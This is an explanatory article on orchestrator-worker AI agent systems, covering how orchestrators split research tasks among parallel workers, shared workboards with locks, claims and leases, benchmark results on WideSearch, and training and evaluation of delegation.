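# Orchestrator-Worker AI Systems with Shared Workboards: How Parallel Agents Divide Work, Repeat It and Recover What They Miss

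## What are orchestrators, workers and shared workboards?

An orchestrator-worker system is a group of AI agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, hands them to worker agents that run at the same time, and combines what they return. Some of these systems also have a shared workboard, a document or database that every worker can read and update with its progress and findings. Developers use the design mainly for jobs with many separate pieces, such as gathering material for a research report, reviewing a large change to a program or filling in a long table.

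Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent in *How we built our multi-agent research system* as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a web search, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then rereads all of that text and writes its next request, repeating this until it writes an answer. Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Engineers measure the length of the text in tokens, and usually the cost as well. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

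### One task, done two ways

Suppose a single agent has the small task of listing the board members of fifty companies, with each person's role and the year they joined. It searches for the first company, opens its investor page, notes ten or so names and moves on to the next. If each company takes one minute and 10,000 tokens of search results and web pages, the whole list takes fifty minutes and half a million tokens.

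The first problem is that the context window fills up. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the software truncated any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which on these figures happens at the twentieth company. The lost text may include names the agent has already found or the plan it made at the start. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory for this reason. With a larger window, the same problem occurs later in the list. Searching in sequence is also slow, and although an agent can run several searches at once, every result still goes into the same context.

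Early errors are harder to see. If, at the third company, the agent settles on a directory site that lists last year's boards, nothing in the later steps prompts it to check again, and it keeps treating the old names as correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Web2BigTable* that when a single agent takes on a large task, its context fills up, its errors compound, and its initial plan cannot adapt to later discoveries. They present this as the motivation for their own system and do not test it separately.

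There is some evidence that stopping too early mattered as much as running out of room. In *WideSearch*, a test of table-building tasks like this one, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the tool calls of single agents running on several models of that year. Depending on the model, the agents averaged 3 to 22 searches per task and opened one to six pages. People doing a sample of the same tasks consulted 44 pages on average. The comparison is rough because search results also contain some text, but agents that open six pages have probably stopped early rather than run out of room. In the transcripts, Wong and colleagues found agents that split the question incompletely or gave up when a first search returned nothing.

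An orchestrator with five workers cuts the same list into blocks of ten companies and writes a brief for each worker. According to Anthropic, a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The second worker's brief might read: "Find the current directors of companies 11 to 20. Use each company's own investor page or latest annual filing. Return a table with company, name, role and year joined. Leave all other companies alone." That worker starts with an almost empty context, reads about 100,000 tokens and returns a table of perhaps 3,000. The orchestrator therefore reads about 15,000 tokens of results instead of half a million, and the search takes about ten minutes, plus the time needed to divide the work and merge the results.

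This design uses more tokens than a single agent, because the workers together still read everything the single agent would have read, and the briefs and reports add to that. But it limits how far a worker's mistake spreads. A worker that trusts the outdated directory gets ten companies wrong instead of fifty, although a mistake in the orchestrator's instructions still affects every block.

Anthropic reports trying nearly this task with every company in the S&P 500's information technology sector. A lead agent with subagents found the right answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This is one example, which the company picked to illustrate its own product.

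Huang and colleagues put the difference between the two designs into symbols. A single agent draws its next action from

x(t+1) ~ π( · | q, h(t) ),

where π is the agent's way of choosing, q is the question and h(t) is everything the agent has done and seen so far. With an orchestrator the choice splits into two levels:

(τ₁, …, τₙ) ~ π_o( · | q ) and xᵢ ~ π_w( · | τᵢ, m ).

The orchestrator π_o splits the question into subtasks τ₁ to τₙ. Each worker π_w produces a partial result xᵢ from its own subtask and the board m. The board is optional, and many systems leave it out. Dividing the work this way replaces the long history h with several short ones. The full version also gives the orchestrator and the workers a store of learned skills.

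### How workers relate to one another

Suppose the second worker discovers that company 14 has bought company 37, which is on the fourth worker's list. The way the system connects the two workers determines whether the fourth one learns of the purchase.

Isolated workers report only to the orchestrator, which may or may not notice, once the reports are in, that one worker's finding matters to another. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent waited for a whole set of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck in such systems. In its example of a code review, a security worker finds a flaw that matters to the worker judging the program's architecture. The orchestrator has to recognise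 the link and pass the finding on, and important details often disappear after several such handoffs. The guide still recommends starting with this arrangement, because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination.

If workers can message one another, the second worker can write directly to the fourth, but it has to know whose list company 37 is on. In larger systems, a router handles this by delivering each message to the agents that subscribe to its topic. If the router drops a message or files it under the wrong topic, the message is lost without any visible failure. Messages also take up room in the recipient's context, and Anthropic found that its early agents distracted each other with excessive updates.

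With a shared board, the second worker can record the acquisition without knowing who needs the news, and the fourth finds it the next time it reads the board. But the fourth worker has to check the board before it finishes with company 37, and each check uses tokens. The guide also warns that two agents may investigate the same lead if they aren't explicitly coordinated. Worse, agents may keep reacting to each other's entries, using tokens without getting nearer to an answer.

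Real systems mix these arrangements. The purest form of shared store in the guide has no coordinator, whereas Web2BigTable keeps an orchestrator and gives its workers a common text document with a checklist of subtasks and a space for each worker's results. The guide also describes teams whose members take tasks from a shared queue but cannot easily see one another's findings, so the queue is in effect a board that holds little besides assignments. The guide bases its advice on engineering experience and gives no measurements to support it.

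### Two ancestors from 1980

The idea of programs cooperating through a common store is much older than language models. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a program from Carnegie-Mellon University that took spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. The program had a 1,011-word vocabulary and interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly.

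Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources. One turned segments of sound into likely syllables, another looked up words that contained those syllables, and another checked strings of words against a grammar. The programs did not call each other. Each wrote its guesses, with a credibility rating, to a global database called the blackboard, and each had a condition that determined when it could act. A new syllable on the blackboard met the word program's condition, and that program then joined a queue. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one. The blackboard thus stored the unfinished solution, and changes to it triggered the other programs. It could hold rival guesses, such as "till" and "tell" for the same stretch of sound, until other evidence favoured one of them.

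In a passage that appears in *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*, H. Penny Nii of Stanford University described a blackboard system as a group of intelligent agents who gather around a blackboard, read it, think about the state of the solution and write up their conclusions. The scheduler in Hearsay-II ran only one action at a time, although Nii's description suggests agents all working at once. Hearsay-II's blackboard served to combine different kinds of knowledge, whereas a modern board mostly has to keep similar workers from interfering with each other as they run in parallel.

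*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) instead describes a network of computers that share no memory and can only send messages. A computer with a task to hand out becomes its manager and broadcasts a short description of the task, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they receive and bid on the most attractive. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract. The winner, called the contractor, may split the task again and become a manager itself. In Smith's example, a network tracks vehicle traffic. Computers with processing power but no sensors announce a listening task, sensor stations bid to the nearest manager, and the manager picks a set of stations that covers its area. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

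The protocol also allows directed contracts, in which a manager that already knows which computer should do the job awards it without an announcement or bids. The chosen computer may accept or refuse. An orchestrator that sends out briefs does something similar, but its workers usually can't refuse.

Some recent systems have gone back to letting agents volunteer for work. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answers questions from a large collection of data files. The system sorts the files into groups and gives each group to a helper agent, which studies its files in advance. The main agent posts a request on a blackboard without addressing it to anyone. Each helper decides whether its files can help and, if so, writes a reply.

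On a board of assigned subtasks, the orchestrator first decides who does what, and the board then records those decisions along with progress and findings. Salemi and colleagues object that assignment requires the orchestrator to know what each agent is good at, which is unrealistic when agents hold different and changing knowledge. The objection is fair in their setting, where every helper has read different files. It is much weaker in the example of the fifty companies, where the five workers may be copies of one model with the same tools, so the orchestrator would have no reason to pick one volunteer over another.

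Systems that share this name also differ in who can read the replies. In the system of Salemi and colleagues, helpers can see the requests, but replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that the helpers do not influence one another. Because they never see each other's findings, the helpers are isolated workers in the sense that matters for avoiding repeated work.

### Measuring wide and deep search

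WideSearch has become a common benchmark for these designs. Wong and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, collected 200 tasks from real user queries, half in English and half in Chinese. Each task requires a complete table built from the public web. One covers every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with date, tour name, country, city and venue, and its correct table has 533 rows. They excluded questions that a model could answer from memory, or that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten pages. In a trial on 100 of the tasks, people took an average of 2.3 hours per task.

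Every task has a key, one or more columns that identify a row, such as the date of a concert. To score a submission, a program uses the key to match the submitted rows with the correct ones, then compares them cell by cell. It applies exact rules to some columns and uses a language model to judge others, such as venue names. This produces three scores, and a made-up task can show how they differ. The task asks for the chair of each of five companies and the year of appointment, with the company as the key.

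| Company | Chair | Year | What the agent submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Ana Ruiz | 2019 | correct row |
| Birch | Tom Lindqvist | 2021 | correct row |
| Cedar | Mei Tan | 2016 | correct row |
| Dogwood | Paul Okafor | 2020 | right name, wrong year |
| Elm | Ruth Stein | 2023 | nothing |

The success rate counts only perfect tables, so this attempt scores zero. Row F1 scores each row as entirely right or wrong. The agent submitted four rows and three are right, so precision is 75 percent. It found three of the five required rows, so recall is 60 percent. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 66.7. Item F1 applies the same formula to single cells. Eleven of the twelve submitted cells are right, and the correct table has fifteen, so the score is 81.5. Wong and colleagues run each task several times, usually four, and report both the average and the best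 attempt.

Success rates on WideSearch can be very low even when most cells are right. If an agent got each cell right 99.9 percent of the time, independently, a table of 1,000 cells would be perfect in about 37 percent of attempts. At 99 percent, it would be perfect about once in 23,000 attempts. Real errors cluster, which improves the odds somewhat, but the English tasks average 939 cells and the Chinese tasks 2,001. Ten people each worked alone on two tasks, with any tools and unlimited time, and produced perfect tables for only 20 percent of the tasks. Row F1 is usually more informative than success rate for comparing designs.

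The tasks are also unusually easy to divide, since one row seldom depends on another. XBench-DeepSearch, by contrast, has 100 expert-written questions, and *ReThinker* (2026) describes each as requiring several steps of retrieval and reasoning across sources. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the agent must name a fifth-generation Korean girl group given only that one member has a brother twelve years younger.

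## How should the orchestrator divide a task among workers?

The standard design divides a task without a shared board. Anthropic described it in June 2025 when it explained how Claude's Research feature works. The workers are isolated from one another, so only the orchestrator's briefs keep their work from overlapping.

A user's question goes to a lead agent, which plans its approach and starts three to five subagents in parallel. When their findings come back, the lead agent either starts more subagents or stops. Once it stops, a separate citation agent uses the draft report and the source documents to work out where each citation belongs. The citation agent runs last because it needs the finished text.

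### What a brief contains and how many workers to use

The lead agent's early briefs left out much of what Anthropic now asks for, and could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. A fuller objective would have specified which shortage the user meant, and boundaries would have kept the two from repeating each other's work.

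Guidance on tools and sources prevents other failures. A subagent searching the public web will not find information that exists only in a company's Slack messages. Testers also noticed that early agents chose content farms, which are written to rank high in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. Adding advice about source quality to the prompts helped.

The lead agent also has to choose the number of workers, and Anthropic found that agents judge this badly. Early versions of its system started 50 subagents for simple queries, so the company added rules to the prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may use more than ten subagents. The rules only work if the lead agent classifies the question correctly, and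 Anthropic doesn't report how much they improved results on their own.

### Where to make the cuts

In the example of the fifty companies, each worker took a block of companies. This split by entity requires the orchestrator to know the list in advance, so it doesn't suit tasks where the goal is to find the list. It also works badly when the entities differ greatly in size, because one worker can get most of the work while the others finish early.

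Splitting a task by period gives each worker a range of dates and needs no list. It works only when the sources are organized by date, as news archives are, and the events aren't concentrated in a few years.

An orchestrator can also split a task by category. One WideSearch task is to list every AMD processor with the Zen design released from 2014 to 2024, which takes 331 rows. The orchestrator could assign each product line, such as desktop, server or laptop chips, to a different worker. But categories can overlap. AMD also sells a PRO line for businesses, and a PRO laptop chip fits two categories, so two workers may list it or each may leave it to the other.

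When the orchestrator splits a task by source, each worker looks for the same information in a different place. This repeats work on purpose, so it saves little effort, but it helps when any one source may be incomplete.

*InfoSeeker* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that split one task by source and then by entity. The task was to list the Paris restaurants with three Michelin stars at the end of 2024, with each one's cuisine and address. One worker searched the Michelin Guide and another searched Wikipedia. Together they produced ten names, and the system then gave each of ten workers one restaurant to look up. It could not split the work by restaurant at first because it did not yet have the list.

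If the data are already available, the orchestrator can write one brief and have ordinary software turn it into many subtasks. Rose, Laws and colleagues (2026) built *APWA*, in which a manager agent writes a template with blanks and software fills them from a table to create thousands of subtasks. They tested it on finding personal details in text records. When they put 4,096 records into a single prompt, the model failed on every attempt. APWA finished every attempt in an average of 221 seconds, but its accuracy score fell from 0.77 at 512 records to 0.54 at 4,096.

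Splitting by job title did much worse in their tests. In one run, MegaAgent, an earlier system in which a boss agent creates teams, divided a multi-level summary of a literary work among a scene summariser, an act summariser and a full-text summariser. The scene summariser was slow, and the orchestrator ended the task too early. This division puts most of the reading on one worker, and the other two probably can't do much until it finishes. MegaAgent produced no output in 60 to 80 percent of attempts, depending on the task. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini while the other systems ran on the newer GPT-5.4 mini, so the older model may also have contributed.

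### Adding a layer of managers

In the restaurant example, a mid-level manager agent made both splits. InfoSeeker has a host agent at the top, managers below it and workers below them. The host plans one step at a time and picks a manager with the right tools, such as web search or a browser. The manager splits the step into subtasks, starts the workers and checks what they return. If the results fall short, it sends out revised subtasks. Once the results are good enough, it passes a single summary to the host.

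The host's context contains only the original question, its own steps and the summaries, so it grows with the number of steps, not the number of workers. However, this design adds another handoff where detail can be lost.

Lee and colleagues report that their system reached a row F1 of 50.1 and a success rate of 8.4 percent on the English half of WideSearch, at about $2 per task. The best row F1 among the multi-agent systems they compare it with is 38.5. But Huang and colleagues compare their own results on all 200 tasks with the same figures for those systems, so at least one of the two comparisons mixes different sets of tasks. Lee and colleagues report no run without the managers, so it is unclear how much the extra layer contributes.

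In a test on 20 randomly chosen tasks, the time fell from 911 seconds with one worker to 162 seconds with 17, which is 5.6 times faster. If part of the job speeds up in proportion to the number of workers and the rest doesn't speed up at all, these figures imply that the rest takes about 115 seconds. That time would include planning, merging and waiting for the slowest worker.

### Workers that write need separate files

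Workers that read the same web page waste some tokens, but workers that edit the same file can undo each other's work. Physicists at the Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics faced this problem in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026). Their agents translated a theorem from quantum physics into Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. The full library had about 227,000 lines in 705 files.

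In Lu and colleagues' system, the orchestrator sorts the remaining work into groups of files that don't overlap and starts three to five workers at once. Each worker gets its instructions, any background notes, files to edit and files to read, but cannot see the orchestrator's conversation. When the workers finish, the orchestrator merges their changes and checks the whole project with Lean. Lu and colleagues separate the files because two agents that edit the same one produce conflicting changes, which are hard to reconcile. They don't measure how often that happens.

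The separation is only a convention, and no software prevents a worker from editing a file outside its group. The subtasks can also still depend on each other, because a proof in one file may use a definition from another. A worker that changes the definition can therefore break a proof it never opened. The check of the whole project is meant to catch this.

The orchestrator also divided some jobs by stage. Before a hard proof, a cheap agent searched Lean's library for useful results and wrote a memo with their exact statements. A more expensive agent then used the memo to write the proof. Lu and colleagues report that finding the right existing result often saved the most effort. The strongest models wrote the proofs because an error there affects later work, whereas a failed search is easy to repeat.

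### One concert list, split two ways

Huang and colleagues use the Taylor Swift task from WideSearch to show how much the choice of split can matter. They count 534 rows in the correct table, one more than Wong and colleagues do, and the table covers six tours.

Without learned rules, the orchestrator in Web2BigTable split the task by period. Six workers took 2010–2011, 2012–2013, 2014–2015, 2016–2018, 2019–2023 and 2024–2025, and the system submitted 234 rows. With learned rules, the orchestrator split the task by tour. Five tours got one worker each, two workers shared the much larger Eras Tour, and an eighth worker looked for gaps. The system then assigned two more workers to the Red Tour, whose data seemed incomplete. The workers returned 653 rows, or 556 without duplicates.

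Row F1 and the row counts give the number of correct rows, provided that both come from the same run. For S submitted rows, T true rows and C correct rows, F1 = 2C/(S + T), so C = F1 × (S + T)/2.

| Split | Rows submitted | Row F1 | Implied correct rows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By period | 234 | 26.8 | 103 | 44% | 19% |
| By tour | 556 | 93.8 | 511 | 92% | 96% |

On these figures, the split by period missed most of the concerts and also got more than half of its own rows wrong.

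Huang and colleagues blame time windows that mixed several tours and a worker overwhelmed by the five years from 2019 to 2023. The second explanation is weak because, by their own dates, no tour took place between 2018 and 2023, so that worker had only the first year of the Eras Tour to cover. Splitting tours between workers was probably more of a problem. The Speak Now, Red and Eras tours were each split between two workers, and because websites tend to list concerts by tour, both workers had to find the same list and take part of it. A worker with one tour can also search for it by name, while Huang and colleagues found that searches for a range of years returned noisy results.

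The F1 score of 93.8 can't be right for the table described. Of its 556 rows, 142 are for the Red Tour, which had only 86 shows, so at least 56 rows must be wrong. That leaves at most 500 correct rows, for an F1 of at most 91.7. A score of 93.8 would take 511 correct rows, which is possible only if the Red Tour had at least 97 shows.

The item F1 of 79.7 that Huang and colleagues give for the split by period doesn't fit either. That split returned 234 of 534 rows, so even with every cell correct it would score only 60.9 if missing rows count against it. Perhaps the counts and scores come from different runs, or the scoring program ignored missing rows. The split by tour may still have been much better, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The split by tour also had more workers, a gap check and a second round, so the comparison changes several things at once.

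### Learning the rules from practice tasks

The orchestrator's rules came from 20 practice queries, each paired with a correct table. Huang and colleagues made the queries by changing details of benchmark tasks, such as the number of entities or the range of years. The system improved its rules in a three-stage loop.

In the *run* stage, it answers the practice queries and logs every worker's searches and steps. In the *verify* stage, a cheap model summarizes each log, covering how the task was split, the searches and the points of failure. A program compares the answer with the correct table cell by cell. The resulting error report lists missing kinds of rows, columns with many mistakes, and problems such as truncated context.

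In the *reflect* stage, a language model groups the queries by the kind of split they need, regardless of topic, and writes a rule file for each group. The files must use placeholders instead of names from the practice queries so that the rules carry over to new tasks. The model also writes a file that the orchestrator uses to choose rules for each kind of question. The system adds new files without overwriting old ones, and the language models don't change. Huang and colleagues freeze the files before the real test.

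The rule file in the concert case covers lists of named things, such as tours, brands or athletes. Under its rules, the orchestrator must split the work by name, never by period, and divide any entity with more than 80 expected rows by region. It must also assign a worker to look for gaps, and run a second round if more than 10 percent of rows are still missing. The orchestrator followed these rules only loosely. It gave the Red Tour to one worker although the tour had more than 80 shows, and then had to assign two more workers to it.

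Huang and colleagues also ran the whole system without the learned splitting rules:

| Measure | With learned rules | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch success rate | 38.5 | 7.0 |
| WideSearch row F1 | 63.5 | 45.2 |
| WideSearch item F1 | 80.1 | 62.9 |
| XBench-DeepSearch accuracy | 73.0 | 41.0 |

This comparison is better evidence than the concert case because each WideSearch score is an average over four runs of 200 tasks. GPT-5 mini, the orchestrator's model, reached a row F1 of 22.1 on its own. The rules account for about 18 of the 41 points the full system gained over that single agent. On XBench-DeepSearch, where the questions are much harder to split, the rules account for 32 of 38 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to disjointed chains of reasoning when the orchestrator has no rules.

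The practice queries may resemble the test tasks. If each came from a different WideSearch task, at most 20 of the 200 test tasks have a close relative among them. Even if the rules turned all 20 from failures into successes, that would explain only 10 of the 31.5 points of success rate. The system also learned separate rules for each benchmark, so the results show only that it can adapt to a known kind of task. Someone with a new kind of task would first need about 20 examples with correct answers.

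### Training the model to delegate

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by running it on many tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

The best-known example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its orchestrator runs what the company calls an agent swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a swarm as a system whose orchestrator creates workers as the task requires, with different roles, models and tools, instead of using a fixed set. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps for its successor K2.6. These figures don't measure how well the swarm divides the work. Moonshot trains the orchestrator with a measure called critical steps, which penalises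 it for starting workers that don't speed up the task.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, define a similar measure:

critical steps = main agent's steps + the longest worker's steps, summed over each round of delegation.

Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and sends out five workers that take 20 steps each. The total is 110 steps, of which 30 are critical, so the speedup is 3.7. If one worker needs 60 steps, the critical steps rise to 70 and the speedup falls to 2.1. Adding a sixth worker that repeats another's 20 steps would raise the original speedup to 4.3 without helping with the task. Wu and colleagues therefore consider speedup together with accuracy and total tokens.

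Moonshot trained the K2.5 orchestrator while its workers stayed fixed. Wu and colleagues train the orchestrator and workers together, so their main concern is how to assign credit for a result. A worker may send a misleading report in an attempt that succeeds anyway, or a useful one in an attempt that fails. If every worker shares the team's result, training rewards the misleading report and penalises the useful one.

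Their method, LEAD-RL, makes four attempts at each question. An attempt's reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and its advantage is

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The main agent always receives its attempt's number. For the workers, another model labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58, and a harmful report in the successful attempt gets 0 instead of +1.73. Neutral reports keep the attempt's number. The method then scales down the workers' numbers so that attempts with many workers don't dominate the training.

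Wu and colleagues compared four versions of one model on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts. The three versions trained with reinforcement learning all started from the model in the first row.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Reports labelled helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 403 | 27.1% |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 422 | 27.4% |
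| Both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 21.2% |
| Both, with credit by report (LEAD-RL) | 73.5% | 244 | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose one point over the starting model, a difference that chance alone could produce on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Critical steps fell much more, by about 40 percent. Training only the main agent made the model slightly worse, but this isn't a test of Kimi K2.5, which is a different model with its own training data.

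Training also seems to affect whether a model benefits from workers at all. Before any LEAD-RL training, Ling-3-Flash, the base model, scored 59.0 percent alone and 58.0 percent with workers. Afterwards it scored 66.5 percent alone and 73.5 percent with workers. Three larger models gained 6 to 9 points from workers in the same software without LEAD-RL, so a model doesn't necessarily need this training to delegate well.

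### How well do models delegate?

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 166 office tasks, such as managing a course website or surveying research papers. They wrote a delegation plan for each task in advance. The plans called for workers in 89 tasks, and the main agent could do the other 77 efficiently by itself. The researchers then counted how often each model failed to delegate when the plan called for it, and how often it delegated unnecessarily.

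| Model | Failed to delegate when needed | Delegated without need |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% |

Whenever one error rate is higher, the other is lower. The models seem to differ mostly in how readily they delegate, and much less in how well they recognise the tasks that call for it. If a model delegated at random, its two error rates would add up to 100 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's add up to 101 percent, so it did about as well as chance at choosing when to delegate. Kimi K3 has the best total, at 67 percent.

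Instructions can also change how readily a model delegates. With general-purpose workers available, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to delegate in 53 percent of the tasks that called for it and delegated unnecessarily in 9 percent of the rest. With specialised workers, such as a financial analyst and an academic researcher, those rates were 17 and 57 percent. Making the model plan first had a similar effect, with rates of 16 and 61 percent.

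It is less clear that following the plans would help. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash their own plans, it followed them almost perfectly, but on the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. On the tasks it solved, their indices imply that it took about 13 percent fewer critical steps than a single agent and cost about 3.2 times as much. They wrote the plans to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep bulky search results out of the main agent's context, so "needed" in the table means worth doing for speed and context, not necessary for a correct answer.

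Across all 166 tasks, the effect of allowing delegation depended on the model. Qwen3.8 Max solved 10 percentage points more tasks than it did as a single agent, for about $1 more per task. Kimi K3 made the same gain and cost $0.40 less per task. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.20 more per task and solved fewer. Some of the gains had little to do with dividing the work. Ding and colleagues compared runs that allowed delegation with single-agent runs, and in 305 of the 625 pairs where the run that allowed delegation did better, the main agent had done the whole task itself.

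## How does a shared workboard keep parallel workers in step?

Workers' briefs stay fixed after the orchestrator sends them, even though the job often changes. A worker may finish early, or find a source that would save the others a lot of searching. Workers can share such news on a workboard while they work, but this is safe only if the system has rules about who may write where and how a worker takes a new subtask.

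### Web2BigTable's board

Huang and colleagues keep their board in a Markdown file, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. The orchestrator creates the file before any worker starts. For the list of fifty companies, it might look like this:

| Part | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Companies 1 to 10, finished. Companies 11 to 20, in progress. One line for each block | The orchestrator, at the start |
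| Shared context | The four columns, the date format and the instruction to use each company's own investor page | The orchestrator, at the start |
| Worker slots | One labelled space per worker, such as t2_result for the second worker's table and notes | Only that worker |

Each worker can read the whole file but write only in its own slot, so it can't change or delete another worker's findings. It also can't tick off its own subtask, so presumably the orchestrator or the surrounding software updates the checklist.

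The system also locks the file during each write, so a second program has to wait until the first has finished. Separate slots alone wouldn't be enough, because a program usually changes part of a text file by reading the whole file, altering that part and writing everything back. If two programs did this at the same time, the copy saved last would replace the other, and one worker's new rows would be lost.

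The system answers a question in these steps:

1. The orchestrator splits the question into subtasks of 10 to 20 items each and creates the board with a checklist and empty slots.
2. The software starts the workers, up to ten at a time.
3. Each worker reads the board and looks up a stored skill, which is a written procedure or a small program, that suits its subtask.
4. The worker takes one step, such as a web search or writing a result.
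5. If the worker has something to post, the software locks the file, writes the new text into the worker's slot and releases the lock.
6. The workers repeat steps 3 to 5, each at its own pace, until the board is complete or they reach a limit on steps.
7. The orchestrator checks the row counts, columns and consistency, and then joins the tables.

Huang and colleagues write the change in the board from one step to the next as an update rule. In plain notation, it is

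m(t+1) = merge( m(t), { hᵢ(t+1) : i in A(t) } ).

Here m(t) is the board at step t, A(t) is the set of workers active at that step, and hᵢ(t+1) is worker i's own record of what it has done and seen. The merge adds each active worker's contribution to that worker's slot. Because the slots don't overlap, the result is the same whichever worker writes first. If the second worker adds three directors while the fourth adds a note about a takeover, the next version of the board has both.

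The update rule covers only writing to the board. In the formal version of the loop, each worker reads the board before every step. But in the working system, reading the board is one of eight built-in tools, and the model chooses which to use, so a worker could finish its subtask without ever looking at the board. The model also decides which partial findings are worth posting.

### When two workers see the same free subtask

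In Web2BigTable, the orchestrator gives each subtask to one worker, so workers don't compete for them. The drawback is that a worker with an easy block finishes early and has nothing to do. The orchestrator could instead cut the fifty companies into 25 pairs and let five workers take the next free pair whenever they finish one. But if the board only records who is doing what, two workers can take the same pair:

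| Time | Worker A | Worker B | Board entry for task 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Reads "task 7 is free" | | Free |
| 2 seconds | | Reads "task 7 is free" | Free |
| 4 seconds | Writes "A is doing task 7" | | A |
| 6 seconds | | Writes "B is doing task 7" | B |
| Next two minutes | Researches task 7 | Researches task 7 | B |

Locking the file during each write doesn't help, because the two writes never overlapped. Worker B's mistake was acting on something it had read four seconds earlier. Programmers call this a race. In ordinary software, the gap between reading and writing may last microseconds, but a language model can take several seconds to write its next request.

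The risk that two workers claim the same subtask grows with the number of workers. Suppose each worker takes a new subtask at random times, on average every two minutes, always picks the first free one, and needs four seconds between reading the board and writing its claim. With five workers, there is about a 13 percent chance that another worker reads the board during those four seconds. With twenty workers, the chance is about 47 percent. At the start, when all the workers read an untouched board together, a clash is almost certain.

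An atomic claim prevents this by combining the check and the write into one operation that no other worker can interrupt. Worker A asks for task 7 on the condition that it is free. The software locks the entry, checks that it has no owner, writes A's name and releases the lock. When B's request arrives two seconds later, the software finds A's name there and returns an error, so B asks for task 8, having lost a few seconds instead of two minutes. Programmers call this conditional write a compare-and-set. The system can also let workers ask for "the next free task", so that the software chooses the task and B doesn't get an error.

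A claim only prevents two workers from taking the same entry on the list. If the entries overlap, as in the AMD example where a chip belongs to two product lines, both workers can hold valid claims and still repeat each other's work.

Claims also create a problem when a worker crashes. The board still shows that A is doing task 7, so nobody else takes it. A lease solves this by giving the claim an expiry time. Suppose A takes task 7 at 12:00 with a three-minute lease, and the software that runs A renews the lease every minute. A crashes at 12:01:30, half a minute after the last renewal, so the lease runs out at 12:04. The next worker to ask for a task after that gets task 7.

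A longer lease leaves a dead worker's task untouched for longer, but if the lease is too short, a worker that is merely slow can lose its task and a second worker starts the same job. Huang and colleagues allow a single model reply to take up to 120 seconds, so a one-minute lease could expire in the middle of a reply if the model had to renew it. Having separate software renew the lease is safer. That software should also limit the total time, or it will keep renewing the lease of a worker stuck in a loop.

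A slow worker may also post a result after its lease has expired and another worker has taken the task. The usual remedy is to number the claims. If worker A held claim 1 on task 7 and worker B now holds claim 2, the board rejects any result submitted under claim 1.

### Who decides what happens next

Some boards don't need claims. In the system of Salemi and colleagues, helpers volunteer answers to requests. Two answers to the same request will usually describe different data, so both may be useful to the main agent. Each answer is a plan that names the relevant files, explains how to load and process them, and includes a sample of the data. The main agent can use the plan or ignore it.

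Volunteering has its own drawbacks. Every helper has to consider every request, including the many it will turn down. A request may also get no reply, for example because it is badly worded, and it still uses up one of the only ten actions the main agent has for the whole question.

Other systems have a central agent that chooses who acts. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built one for answering exam-style questions. Its control unit is a language model that reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent, and picks the agents for the next round. Some agents are experts that the system creates for the question, and others have fixed jobs, such as planning, criticising errors or deciding whether the board holds a good enough answer. If the deciding agent hasn't given an answer after four rounds, every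 agent proposes one and the system picks the answer most similar to the rest.

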